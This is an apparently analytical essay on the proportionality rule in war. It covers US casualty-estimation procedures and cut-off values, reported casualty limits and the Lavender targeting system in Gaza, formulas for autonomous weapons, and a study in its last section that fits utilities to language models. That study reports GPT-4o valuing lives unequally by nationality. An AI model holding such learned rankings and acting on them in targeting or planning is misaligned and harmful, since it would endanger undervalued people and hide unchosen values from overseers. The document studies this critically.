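Commanders may not target a listed site, but they may attack a military target next door if they take the site into account. A site can also lose its protection. If the enemy stores weapons in a school, for example, the regional commander or a delegate can take the school off the list and approve an attack. Troops under fire from a listed building do not have to wait for that decision.

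The analyst then works through up to five levels. At each of the first four, the analyst draws a hazard area around the target and checks whether anything protected lies inside it. If nothing does, the estimate is "low" and the analysis can stop. Otherwise the analyst moves to the next level, where tighter restrictions on the weapon usually shrink the area.

| Level | What the analyst assumes | Risk accepted outside the hazard area |
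|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost any conventional weapon in the US inventory | Less than a 10% chance of a serious wound to a person standing in the open |
| 2 | Precision-guided weapons in general | Same as Level 1 |
| 3 | A particular weapon and fuse | Same as Level 1 |
| 4 | A particular weapon, usually bursting underground or inside the target, and the type of building nearby | Less than 1% structural damage to buildings from blast |
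| 5 | Casualties that the earlier levels could not rule out | The analyst estimates their number |

Some harm may therefore be expected even when the estimate at the first three levels is low. If fifty people stood in the open just outside the hazard area, and each had a 9 per cent chance of a serious wound, the average would be 4.5 serious wounds. The Joint Chiefs round the distances up for safety, so the real risk should usually be lower.

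At Level 5, the analyst calculates a figure for each building or outdoor area affected:

casualty estimate = (affected area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The casualty factor is 1 for people outdoors and for buildings that reach into the inner half of the hazard area, and 0.25 for buildings only in the outer half. Suppose 1,500 square feet of a house lie within the outer half, with eight people per 1,000 square feet at night and four by day. The estimate is 1.5 × 8 × 0.25 = 3 casualties at night, and 1.5 by day, which the analyst rounds up to 2. If one corner of the house reached into the inner half, the factor would be 1 and the estimates would be 12 and 6.

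Everyone counts as one person in this calculation, whatever their age. Casualties include the dead and the injured, and non-combatants include prisoners and the wounded. The estimate omits passers-by whose presence nobody can predict, weapons that malfunction, and secondary explosions. It also assumes that the target is correctly identified, although the Joint Chiefs note that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets.

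### The cut-off value

Until 2018, staff compared the Level 5 estimate with the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, a number set in the rules of engagement for each operation. If the estimate was higher than the cut-off, the strike needed approval from the Secretary of Defense or the President, unless they had delegated that power. With a cut-off of 2, the restriction on the house in the example would have been "Day attack only", because only the night-time estimate is higher than 2.

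On paper, the cut-off determined who made the judgment but did not replace it. A strike above the cut-off could still go ahead, and one below it was not automatically lawful. The Joint Chiefs stressed that the estimate was only one input to a commander's decision and that the method did not change anyone's duties under the law of war.

However, the appendix on casualty estimates reduces the fifth question to whether a higher commander must decide, and leaves out whether the harm is excessive. The same page restates the proportionality rule, so the omission is not an instruction to skip comparing the harm with the military advantage. But the worksheet that staff fill in has no line for military advantage.

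Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer, told Defense Daily that the casualty cut-off originated in a failed attempt to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar on 7 October 2001. Gersten was running the operations cell for Predator drones when one of them found Omar leaving his house. A military lawyer in Florida forbade the strike because four people beside Omar might be civilians. Gersten believed they were bodyguards. Omar drove away, and American forces never caught him.

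Several months later, US Central Command held a conference to agree on casualty limits in advance. Gersten says the aim was to let commanders overrule lawyers and "other second guessers". If the limit was six and four people were beside the target, a general could strike without first determining whether the four were civilians.

If Gersten's account is right, the lawyer was stricter than the law requires, because four civilian deaths would not necessarily be excessive for killing the enemy's leader. A preset number could correct that kind of error, but it could also override a lawyer who rightly judged that four deaths were too many for a minor target.

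Cut-off values are classified, so most public figures come from officials' recollections. Defense Daily gives a cut-off of 30 for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Gersten recalled a cut-off of 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander. In the war against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, the cut-off for most targets was zero until the rules were relaxed at the end of 2016.

The public record for Afghanistan is less detailed. Lattimer (2023), who directs a civilian rights organization, reports in *Assessing Israel's Approach to Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities in Gaza* that casualty limits in the Afghan and Iraq wars varied between operations and over time. The median limit was in single digits, and Britain and some other European countries tolerated fewer casualties than the United States.

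### Above and below the number

Gersten also said that when he was a deputy commander in the war against Islamic State in 2015 and 2016, he sometimes needed a value above the cut-off, such as 14 or 15. He would wake General Lloyd Austin, the head of Central Command, to ask for it, and Austin told him "100 times out of 100" to do what he thought best. The count is probably a figure of speech, but Austin's answer suggests that superiors did not always make their own judgment about strikes referred to them. Gersten thought this rightly returned the decision to a commander trained in proportionality.

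The risk that a disproportionate strike goes ahead locally depends on how high the cut-off is. If the cut-off is zero, only strikes with no expected casualties can go ahead locally, so there are none to weigh. If it is 20, strikes expected to cause 1 to 20 casualties can also go ahead locally, and the army complies with the law only if somebody compares the expected casualties of each strike with its military advantage.

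The United States set a stricter limit for strikes on terrorists outside its own territory. According to the Washington Examiner's *Drone strikes require 'near certainty' of target ID*, a declassified policy required near certainty that no non-combatant would be hurt, except in extraordinary circumstances. This is close to an absolute bar on harming civilians, but the exception lets a person decide otherwise.

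An officer like Gersten could telephone a general, whereas a munition that has lost its radio link can only apply the limit it carries.

### Removal from American doctrine

The Pentagon dropped cut-off values in 2018. A spokesman told Defense Daily that the Pentagon "did not find them to be either effective or useful". Critics and defenders of the values give more specific reasons, and they disagree on both legal and non-legal points.

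David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, argued that the zero value in the war against Islamic State was far stricter than the law requires and prolonged the war, giving Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. He is right about the law. But the cut-off determined who had to approve a strike, so a value of zero did not forbid strikes that would harm civilians. Gersten's calls to Austin show that officers could get approval for such strikes, although Gersten added that discussing a target could take hours when there was time.

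Lattimer reports the opposite worry, that attackers would treat the limit as permission to cause any number of civilian deaths up to it and overlook their separate duty to minimize civilian harm. If the limit is 10 and a smaller bomb would reduce the expected deaths from six to one, the attacker must use the smaller bomb where feasible. The third question in the American procedure covered this duty, but an officer who looked only at the final number could miss it.

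Others wanted to keep some form of numerical limit. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch said that cut-off values forced planners to discuss how many civilian casualties were acceptable. Chris Woods of Airwars, which investigates civilian harm, saw strong evidence that lower values reduced that harm. This evidence is hard to interpret because commanders tend to loosen the rules when fighting moves into dense cities, where more civilians would die under any rule. Apart from this evidence, Woods argued that pilots and planners who never meet the population need some external check.

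The most damaging criticism concerns the casualty estimates. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the Pentagon in 2003, said that planners used historical census figures for Iraq and that the military did not check its predictions against actual deaths. The Pentagon replied that measuring how much a particular estimation tool reduced casualties was generally not practical. Larry Lewis, who co-wrote a study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, strongly disagreed and said that predictions and results differed.

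On 17 March 2017, an American aircraft bombed a building in Mosul to kill two snipers. According to the Pentagon, the bomb set off explosives that Islamic State had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance for two days, and the general who approved the strike did not know the civilians were inside. The investigating officer concluded that the general would have refused if he had known. No cut-off value could have prevented these deaths, because the information behind the decision did not include the civilians.

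The main public policy has not included cut-off values since then. Lattimer notes that the Pentagon's 2022 action plan on civilian harm does not mention them and takes a broader approach to reducing that harm. The estimation procedure is still in use. A course syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) describes five days of training for analysts and cites a version of the procedure dated 31 July 2024.

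JURIST's *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL's Proportionality Rule*, an opinion article from December 2025, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the army's top lawyers and called rules of engagement "stupid". Casualty limits that exist only in rules of engagement are easy to loosen, but the proportionality rule binds the United States whatever those rules permit.

### What manuals say about excess

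Military manuals give no number that could replace the cut-off. The US Department of Defense's Law of War Manual cautions that judging whether civilian harm is excessive "does not necessarily lend itself to quantitative analysis". The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) quotes an amended passage requiring commanders to assess expected civilian harm "in good faith given the information available to the commander at the time".

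Under the Canadian manual, commanders should weigh what an attack contributes to the operation as a whole against its effects on civilians. The Canadian and Belgian manuals also give easy examples, such as a fuel tanker in a crowded city. But an officer cannot determine from that advice or those examples whether four civilian deaths are too many for an attack on one launcher.

In *'Excessive' ambiguity*, Wright (2012), an American military lawyer who served in Iraq, recalls asking a panel of experts at a 2007 training course whether there was any consensus on what "excessive" meant. Their answers ranged from damage that would "shock the conscience" to damage that was "unreasonable". Wright considers the estimation procedure useful but concludes that it does not identify what is excessive. In his experience, American targeting relied almost entirely on rules of engagement, and lawyers rarely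 learned to start from the treaties. In those conditions, officers could easily treat a casualty limit in the rules as settling whether the expected harm was legally excessive.

### Limits reported from Gaza

In April 2024, the magazines +972 and Local Call published interviews with Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, an AI system that identifies people as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Andersin (2025) examines these reports in *The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting* and warns that they are difficult to verify. Lavender reportedly recommended at least 37,000 people as targets in the first six weeks of the war, with an accuracy of about 90 per cent. Analysts reviewed the recommendations and commanders approved the strikes. A second system alerted the army when a suspect entered his home, and the army sometimes marked the house for bombing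 while his family was inside.

Two of the officers told +972 that the army permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior fighter Lavender had marked. They said it had several times authorized more than 100 for a battalion or brigade commander. If this is accurate, Israel set T by the rank of the target, as a programmer might set it by class of vehicle.

In December 2024, the *New York Times* reported a similar number from military records and interviews with officers. An order issued on 7 October 2023 authorized mid-ranking officers to approve strikes that risked up to 20 civilians. The newspaper also reported that senior commanders approved a few strikes on Hamas leaders knowing that each would endanger more than 100 non-combatants. JURIST likewise describes the figure of 20 as an authority given to mid-level commanders.

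The army told the newspaper that its rules had changed after the Hamas attack but that it had followed the law. In reply to the Lavender report, it said that it did not use AI to identify terrorists and that its systems were only tools for analysts. It also said that it weighed the expected harm and military advantage of each target individually rather than by category.

The difference between the two accounts of the number 20 matters legally. The army's reply supports reading it as a limit on the strikes mid-ranking officers may approve, in which case each officer must still judge every strike and refuse one that would kill ten civilians for too little gain. The officers quoted by +972 describe a standing permission to kill up to 20 civilians for any junior fighter, which would replace that judgment. Both accounts could be true if the order required officers to judge each strike but officers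 under pressure stopped doing so.

Human approval of a strike does not guarantee that anyone judged its proportionality. One officer told +972 that he spent about 20 seconds on each target at the approval stage, which is hardly enough time to weigh the value of killing a particular fighter against the lives of the fighter's family and neighbours. If his account is typical, officers approved each strike but relied mostly on the fixed casualty limit to decide whether the expected civilian deaths were acceptable.

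The reported accuracy makes a standing permission harder to defend. If 10 per cent of 37,000 recommendations were wrong, Lavender marked about 3,700 people in error. Someone marked in error may be a civilian. Killing him would then bring no military advantage, but a limit of 20 would still permit the deaths of 20 other civilians. The army could argue that a commander is judged by what he could reasonably have known, but that defence is weak if the army knew the error rate and left officers too little time to check the recommendations.

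In one case, the evidence for the higher figure is stronger because the army itself described the strike. On 31 October 2023, Israeli aircraft bombed the Jabalia refugee camp. The army said it had killed Ibrahim Biari, who commanded a Hamas battalion, along with other fighters, and had destroyed tunnels beneath the buildings. Hamas denied that a commander had died. Airwars counted at least 126 civilians killed, including 69 children.

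An army spokesman said the collapse of nearby buildings was unavoidable. Lattimer replies that if the army meant to destroy the tunnels, it should have included deaths from the collapse in its estimate. He concludes that Israel accepted several times more civilian casualties than the United States and Britain had in their campaigns against Islamic State and other groups. He later puts the gap at "several orders of magnitude", but his figures do not support this, since the 126 deaths are about eight times the 15 that Gersten sought approval for and about four times the value for bin Laden.

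Even the smaller ratio needs careful interpretation, because it compares deaths that occurred with deaths that planners were prepared to risk. The strike also does not show that officers followed a preset limit. A commander who judged the strike on its own facts, considering the value of Biari and the tunnels as targets, could have made the same decision, and the proportionality rule would apply to it in the same way.

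A later strike is even harder to trace to a casualty limit. The National (2024) describes an attack in Beit Lahia on 29 October 2024 that killed between 40 and 70 people. An Israeli officer told the BBC off the record that the target was a spotter with binoculars, while the army said publicly that it had hit Hamas fighters in a precise strike. A former Israeli pilot told The National that the strike was probably a mistake, since forces normally use a very small missile against a spotter. He thought faster target selection after October 2023 might have made such errors more common.

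## Whether "excessive" can be reduced to a formula

Officials chose the casualty limits used in Iraq and Afghanistan. A formula would go further by calculating how much civilian harm is too much for each strike. One candidate is the test by Kwik and colleagues, in which harm divided by advantage must not exceed a threshold p.

Critics doubt that such a formula can work for four main reasons: lives and military advantage have no common unit, "excessive" has no sharp boundary, nobody can list every relevant consideration in advance, and a person should make the decision. Critics often treat these reasons as a single objection, but some would rule out every formula, while others would rule out only a formula with fixed numbers.

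### Lives and military advantage without a common unit

Two values are incommensurable if no common unit measures both. They are incomparable if nobody can say that one outweighs the other or that they are in balance. Civilian deaths and military advantage are incommensurable, but they are not generally incomparable, since nearly everyone would agree that killing a hundred villagers to destroy one supply truck is excessive.

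Noll (2013), in *Analogy at War*, argues that the proportionality rule nevertheless presupposes a third element to which both losses and advantage can relate. He draws on a tradition of reasoning by analogy that goes back to Thomas Aquinas. In the fraction, p has to serve as that third element.

The fraction does not need a common unit. Speed is distance divided by time, and speed limits work even though kilometres and hours measure different things. If harm is a number of deaths and advantage is a number of points on some scale, p is a number of deaths per point. The lack of a common unit means only that somebody has to choose p, as a legislature chooses a speed limit, because measurement cannot determine the right value.

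But the fraction does need a scale that measures how much more one target is worth than another. Suppose officers can only rank a truck, a launcher and a headquarters in order of importance. They could number the three targets 1, 2 and 3, or 1, 2 and 10, since both preserve the order. If p is 1, a strike on the headquarters is allowed to kill up to three civilians under the first numbering and ten under the second, and the officers have no basis for choosing between them. A table with a separate limit for each rank avoids calculating limits from arbitrary numbers, though somebody must still choose each limit.

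### Clear cases at both ends

Suppose four expected civilian deaths are not excessive for destroying a particular launcher. A fifth death hardly seems enough to make the strike unlawful, nor does a sixth. But if we keep adding one death at a time, we eventually reach four hundred, which is clearly excessive. "Excessive" is vague because its ordinary meaning does not fix the point at which the deaths become excessive, whereas software that compares H with T has to switch at an exact number.

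Lawmakers often draw sharp lines through vague matters, such as setting a voting age even though people mature gradually. An army could use two numbers. If all reasonable commanders would accept up to three civilian deaths for destroying a particular launcher and reject more than thirty, the software could strike at three or fewer, hold fire above thirty, and refer anything in between to a commander. A munition that had lost its radio link would have to treat the middle range as forbidden and pass up some lawful strikes. The edges of the middle range are vague too, but designers can set the lower number well within what all reasonable commanders would accept.

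Because "excessive" is vague, a formula cannot find the exact limit on civilian harm. A cautious formula could still stay below that limit, but only if the launcher's military value does not fall.

Some disagreements about "excessive" concern principle rather than borderline cases. Wright contrasts the ICRC's 1987 commentary, which holds that incidental losses should never be extensive, with a group of experts convened at Harvard, who accept extensive harm if the military advantage is high enough. One judge in the Israeli targeted killings case also thought that some harm is too severe for any military benefit to justify. Under the Harvard experts' view, the permitted harm is p × military advantage, however large that becomes. Under the other view, the formula also needs a ceiling, C:

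incidental harm ≤ the smaller of p × military advantage and C

If p is one half and a headquarters is worth 200 points, the formula permits 100 deaths without a ceiling and 50 with a ceiling of 50. A programmer has to decide whether to include a ceiling, though lawyers have not settled whether there should be one.

### Considerations that nobody can list in advance

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser make what they call the anti-codifiability objection. As the blog post *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) explains, the objection assumes that programmers would have to make an autonomous weapon replicate human moral judgment. If no finite set of rules captures that judgment, a weapon that follows programmed rules cannot replicate it.

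Suppose that, in the case of the troop carrier at the village well, the software counts the people, identifies the carrier and applies p. It has no input for whether the well is the only source of clean water for three villages, or whether a ceasefire begins in twenty minutes. A commander who learned either fact would see at once that it mattered. Programmers could add inputs for both, but the next battle would involve other relevant facts that the software had no input for.

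The proportionality rule is narrower than morality as a whole, which weakens the objection somewhat. A commander has to weigh only incidental harm and military advantage, not whether the war is just or whether the villagers deserve gratitude for sheltering refugees. But there is no complete list of the facts that can affect that harm or advantage, such as the well, which adds to the harm, and the ceasefire, which reduces the advantage.

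Because the proportionality rule never requires an attack, the only danger is overlooking a reason not to strike. Designers can reduce it by restricting where the weapon operates. Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two lawyers who oppose a ban on autonomous weapons, give missile defence and an attack on a submerged submarine as examples. A short list of inputs may be enough in those settings, though it is not enough in a village.

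Machine learning also weakens the objection, because software trained on examples can pick up patterns nobody has written down as rules. The software still responds only to the information it receives, and its designers cannot be sure how it will treat a consideration absent from its training. The objection is therefore strong against a fixed list of rules applied in an inhabited area, but weaker against software that learns or that a person can correct.

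### A decision by a person

Someone could object to using a formula even if it always gave the right answer. Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, held that a human being should "decide afresh" each time force is used. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, argues that proportionality requires an informed human decision because the values of lives and military objectives are not fixed, and moral judgment helps to set them. If Asaro is right, p does not exist until the commander decides, so a programmer cannot encode it beforehand. The lawyer Jarna Petman likewise thinks people can weigh the competing interests only case by case.

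Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, quotes all three to disagree with them. He argues that an autonomous weapon carries out targeting rules that people gave it and decides nothing itself, so when it kills, a human has decided to kill. This is a good answer to the fear that nobody is responsible, but it does not fully answer Heyns, because a programmer decides once for many strikes and may never learn who was standing near the targets.

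In *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, MacIntosh (2016) goes further than Heller and defends letting machines formulate, administer and enforce the law, including by implication the law of war. He bases this on the values behind the rule of law. Those values usually include treating like cases alike and announcing rules in advance, and a formula serves both. In targeting, however, two launchers that look alike may differ greatly in military value, and an enemy who has read the formula can work out how many civilians to keep beside each launcher to shield it.

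The best legal basis for requiring a human decision is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which places its duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", clearly meaning people. But the article does not forbid them to use a formula, and it sets no minimum amount of thought for each strike. If the law does require a person to make the comparison, even an error-free formula cannot replace that person, though a commander could still use one for advice.

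### Tables of harm and advantage

Wright proposes a table for military lawyers that needs no numerical scale. The commander grades the expected harm and the anticipated advantage as marginal, moderate or substantial, and looks up the result.

| Military advantage | Marginal harm | Moderate harm | Substantial harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Proportionate | Excessive | Clearly excessive |
| Moderate | Proportionate | Proportionate | Excessive |
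| Substantial | Clearly proportionate | Proportionate | Proportionate? |

Wright's own question mark reflects the dispute over whether extensive harm is ever lawful. He would resolve the doubt in favour of protecting civilians. He adds that where harm and advantage have the same grade, American counterinsurgency doctrine would have the commander refrain from an attack even if it is lawful.

Wright suggests that armed forces define the grades, and gives sample bands for harm but not for advantage: up to one civilian casualty is marginal, two to four is moderate, and five or more is substantial. He also describes a case that the table might help with. Thirty-five enemy soldiers with a tank and four light armoured vehicles are blocking a city bridge next to a block of flats, and an air strike could kill or seriously wound four to nine residents.

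Wright does not apply the table to this case, but the sample bands show that a single casualty can change the result. If the commander grades the advantage as moderate, the attack is proportionate at four casualties, but a fifth raises the harm from moderate to substantial and makes the attack excessive. The estimate runs from four to nine, so the answer depends on which figure the commander uses. If the advantage is substantial, five casualties and five hundred fall into the same cell.

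Commanders still have to grade the harm and the advantage, and "moderate" is no clearer than "excessive". A commander who wants to strike can raise the grade for advantage from moderate to substantial. Wright relies on good faith to prevent this. Under his legal standard, commanders first assess harm and advantage as they honestly see them, and their comparison of the two must then be one that a reasonable commander could make. The table formalizes only the second step. He also suggests that commanders imagine the civilians as people from their own home town, which a table cannot formalize. He concludes that there can be "no bright-line rule" and does not claim to have replaced judgment.

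The roboticist Ronald Arkin adapted the idea of a table to machines. His "ethical governor" is a software component that checks a robot's proposed use of lethal force and can block it. It uses a larger matrix than Wright's, with the same two inputs, an estimate of harm and a grade for the target's military importance. More grades make the jumps between neighbouring cells smaller, but whoever fills in the matrix has to make more decisions. A ten-by-ten table requires a hundred, compared with nine for a three-by-three table. The robot can estimate the harm on the spot, but people have to grade the target's importance before the mission, when they know less about the situation.

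### Counting advantage in lives saved

Winter (2018), in *Autonomous Weapons in Humanitarian Law*, tries to remove incommensurability by measuring both harm and advantage in lives. He builds on the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's proposal to judge an act by adding up the pleasure it causes and subtracting the pain. A weapon's designers would list every relevant gain and harm, including the effects of the operation as a whole and the long-term effects on civilians' health. They would express harm as lives lost and injuries inflicted, and advantage as lives saved and injuries prevented, then adjust the figures for Bentham's factors, such as intensity, duration, certainty and the number of people affected. Under this method, an attack is proportionate if the gain is greater than the harm.

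Policy makers, lawyers, ethicists and officers would set the values before deployment, and the weapon would only do the calculation. Winter sees this as an improvement on soldiers who judge in confusion and fear for their lives. States could also agree to give extra weight to civilian harm. To show that people can put a figure on life, he notes that the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $9.6 million in 2016. Officials use that figure to decide how much to spend on safety. It shows that governments can choose a monetary value for life, but not that $9.6 million was the correct one.

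At the village well, a strike would kill five civilians and save four infantry. If every life counts equally, the harm exceeds the gain and the munition does not strike. Now suppose the carrier would also wound ten soldiers, and that an injury counts as a fifth of a death. The gain rises to 4 + 10 × 1/5, or 6, and the munition strikes. At a tenth of a death per injury, the gain is 5, which only equals the harm. Winter asks how to compare one death with preventing a dozen serious injuries, and leaves the answer to the people who set the values. This approach replaces the exchange rate between lives and military advantage with several exchange rates between different harms to people.

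Winter's proposal also changes the rule. He is wrong to treat proportionality as simply a utilitarian principle, because Bentham would count an enemy soldier's death as a harm and the proportionality rule does not. The rule also prohibits excessive harm, which is not obviously the same as harm greater than the gain in lives. Some military advantages save no lives at all. For example, an invading army that destroys a bridge to cut off the defenders gains a real advantage, although it could save more lives, including its own soldiers', by going home. The rule applies equally to invaders and defenders, so a formula that counted no advantage for the invader in destroying the bridge would not be applying the rule.

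Heller supports autonomous weapons but rejects this part of Winter's argument, which Winter repeated in 2022. Heller writes that putting numbers on advantage and harm is "inherently value-laden" and that the two are often too unlike to compare mathematically. His example is destroying vital civilian infrastructure to destroy one tank with four soldiers in it.

Winter compares weapons with self-driving cars, for which a German expert commission drew up twenty rules. The rules allow manufacturers to program cars to reduce the number of people injured, but not to give weight to age or gender. The commission found that no general rule could settle a choice between one life and another in advance, and wanted the car to return control to its driver in such cases. Winter points out that a weapon cannot always hand control back to a human, because there may be no time or the enemy may have jammed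 its radio.

### Scores learned from annotators

In the hybrid design by Kwik and colleagues, software learns the values that Winter assumed people would have to write down. Human annotators score possible attack outcomes on values such as military advantage and civilian life. A statistical model learns from these scores and predicts how other annotators would score outcomes that nobody has rated. The weapon then applies the legal tests to the predicted scores, using explicit rules that a lawyer can read.

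This design can account for more than an ordering of persons can. Its scoring component also receives the commander's goals and information about the situation, so in principle it could score the last launcher on the front higher than one of fifty. Kwik and colleagues present the system as hypothetical and do not claim that anyone could build it now.

They accept opaque neural networks for scoring harm and advantage because people's assessments of these are already subjective, but they want the legal tests to be transparent. The proportionality test is a single division, which is easy to inspect, but lawyers argue almost entirely about the numbers that go into it. Suppose p is 0.5 and the harm score is 4. If the model scores the advantage at 8, the fraction is 0.5 and the strike is lawful. If it scores the advantage at 7, the fraction is about 0.57 and the strike is unlawful. An investigator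 could check the division but might never learn why the model's score was 8 and not 7. Noll and another lawyer, Markus Gunneflo, have raised the related concern that targeting software hides choices of this kind.

Setting the threshold p also requires a choice, and Kwik and colleagues do not specify who makes it. The threshold is meaningful only relative to the annotators' scale. If a new team scores every advantage a tenth higher, the same p permits a tenth more harm, even though nobody has decided to accept more civilian deaths.

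Counting the dead in past wars would not give the right value of p. The Lieber Institute pointed out in March 2026 that the law applies to specific attacks, not to the ratio of civilians to combatants killed in a whole conflict. An article on Just Security adds that outside observers can see civilian deaths but often not the military advantage. Training data built from public records would probably have the same gap.

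Numerical models can also rest on assumptions that have no basis in law. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) describes a simulated planning cell in which a human operator and an AI adviser assess proportionality together. The simulation began with a lawful balance, but under high uncertainty the military advantage fell below zero while the expected harm stayed high. This happened partly because the model tied military advantage to the authority each partner held, although in law a target's value does not depend on who has authority to attack it.

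### How far experts agree

Annotators can teach software what "excessive" means only if they broadly agree. In *Unreliable Protection* (*European Journal of International Law*, 2020), De Wijze, Statman and colleagues tested whether experts agree. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, they surveyed 289 academics from 11 countries who specialized in law or the ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. Each participant read two wartime scenarios and answered questions about how much civilian harm would be legitimate.

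De Wijze and colleagues examined whether experts converged on similar answers, responded to the factors that ought to matter, and resisted bias. The academics and officers, unlike the public, responded well to the relevant factors and understood the principle in the abstract, but neither group came reasonably close to agreement on actual cases. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, said they had hoped experts would help them find the coefficient (p) that turns military value into a permitted number of deaths, "but they couldn't".

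The Israel Democracy Institute reports that Americans and non-Americans differed widely, among both academics and officers. Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian casualties than American officers did. Daniel Statman, who helped draft the Israeli army's ethical code, described the Israelis as far less tolerant than their "international counterparts", but the only foreign officers in the study were American. Questionnaire answers also do not show what officers approve in war, and the study predates the war that began in October 2023.

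There may be a right answer even though officers disagree, as there can be when doctors disagree about a diagnosis. A later test can often show which doctor was right, but no comparable test exists for proportionality. The disagreement also does not prove that a formula would do better. Suppose three officers would accept 2, 7 and 51 deaths for the same target. The mean is 20 and the median is 7. Software could apply either figure consistently, but that is no reason to choose one over the other. If the number in an army's software is too permissive, it affects every strike, rather than only those approved by one overly permissive officer.

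For weapons, the experts' poor agreement may matter less than the fact that their answers responded to the considerations the rule makes relevant. A fixed casualty limit cannot respond to them. The experiment therefore counts against fixed limits, though it also weakens the claim that human judgment reliably protects civilians.

Some of those involved have stopped looking for a number. *In Bello Proportionality*, a 2022 article on the study's philosophical implications, suggests viewing proportionality through virtue ethics, which focuses on the character of the person who acts. Amichai Cohen of the Israel Democracy Institute would concentrate on how an army reaches its decision and investigates civilian harm afterwards. Neither proposal gives a programmer a value for p. Anyone who tests software on such decisions faces the same difficulty. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025),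 a benchmark for language models, had to set its own thresholds for acceptable civilian harm.

### Machines and imaginary soldiers

Heller thinks critics of autonomous weapons compare machines with an ideal soldier who sees accurately, reasons well, controls fear and anger, and reliably acts on that reasoning. No such soldier exists, he argues, because bias, fatigue and emotion distort human decisions, especially in combat. He sees no reason to believe that soldiers make the assessments that proportionality requires any better than machines do. A person who fires a cruise missile cannot know who will be near the target when it arrives, perhaps fifteen minutes later.

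Heller is right that critics should not credit people with a skill that experiments have failed to find. But in his most vivid example, a frightened recruit who has not slept for thirty-six hours meets two boys with toy guns. The recruit has to decide whether the boys are fighters, which is a question of distinction, not proportionality. A fairer comparison for a weapon whose values officials set in advance is a commander planning an attack, who usually judges proportionality with the help of a staff. Commanders under fire, however, are closer to the recruit.

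Heller also expects precise weapons to make the assessment easier. He argues that if a tiny drone fires three grams of explosive at a military leader's forehead, the expected civilian harm is zero and the attack is always proportionate. This holds only if the drone has identified the right person, and it doesn't extend to targets such as missile launchers, which three grams of explosive cannot destroy. He also considers the assessment easy for a target as valuable as Osama bin Laden, because only massive civilian harm would be excessive. In both examples, people have settled the target's value before the weapon calculates anything.

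Heller's comparison is relevant to whether an army should use autonomous weapons, since a machine that makes fewer mistakes than soldiers would save lives. It does not establish that a particular strike is lawful. If a weapon kills thirty people to destroy what its operators could have recognized as a wreck, the army cannot defend the strike by showing that a tired soldier might have killed forty.

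### Fixed formulas and adjustable ones

Of the four objections, only the demand for a human decision on each attack would rule out every formula that replaces that decision. This demand has serious moral support, but the treaty's text does not clearly impose it. Incommensurability does not rule out any formula, but it does make the choice of p a value judgment rather than a measurement. Vagueness still allows a cautious threshold.

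No one can list every relevant fact, and attacks that cause equal harm can offer very different military advantages. Both problems are more serious for a formula whose inputs and numbers stay the same from one battle to the next. Such a formula can avoid excessive attacks only if it sets very low limits on civilian harm or few civilians are present. A commander can avoid much of this difficulty by regrading a launcher whenever the front moves and adding facts that the software lacks, but the commander is then making most of the proportionality judgment and using the formula only for arithmetic.

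## Rankings that language models learn from data

Large language models learn from huge collections of text and can acquire preferences between groups of people that their developers never chose. Such a model is more likely to influence targeting through planning software than from inside a munition. Toby Drinkall's *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* lists several American contracts for this kind of software, including one for Thunderforge, a prototype from Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft that is meant to draft operational plans and suggest courses of action. If planning software also recommended targets or casualty limits, a ranking it had learned could affect who dies, even if the munition followed a fixed formula.

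### How researchers measure a learned ranking

Asking a model whether it values some nationalities above others reveals little, because it may answer no even when its choices favour some of them. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) therefore gave 23 models many choices between two outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. The study asked each question twenty times, listing each outcome first in ten of them, to cancel out any tendency to pick the first option.

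They then looked for a set of utilities that would explain the answers. Each outcome gets an average utility μ and a spread σ, and the probability that the model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the value in its brackets is 0, the model picks each outcome half the time, and if it is 1, the model picks x about 84 per cent of the time. A computer adjusts μ and σ for every outcome until the predictions match the model's answers as closely as possible. If a model often preferred x to y, y to z and z to x, no utilities would fit well. Mazeika and colleagues report that the utilities fitted to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, predicted 92 per cent of its choices on pairs left out of the fitting. For a program that answered at random, the figure was 50 per cent.

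To compare lives, they varied both the number of people and the country, and fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

One life from country 1 is worth M lives from country 2 when the two utilities are equal. Since ln(1) is 0, this gives

M = e^((b₁ − b₂) ÷ a₂)

For instance, if a₂ is 0.5 and b₁ exceeds b₂ by 1.15, M is about 10. Mazeika and colleagues found roughly this rate in GPT-4o, with ten American lives equal to one Japanese life. Nigerians ranked highest of the eleven nationalities, followed by Pakistanis and Indians, and Americans ranked lowest.

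Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more similar utilities, which they think is due to overlapping training data. An army that checked one company's model against another's might therefore be reassured by their agreement when both have the same bias.

### How far the exchange rates can be trusted

The ten-to-one rate is fragile, partly because it depends exponentially on the difference between b₁ and b₂. If that difference shrinks from 1.15 to 0.27, M drops from 10 to 1.7.

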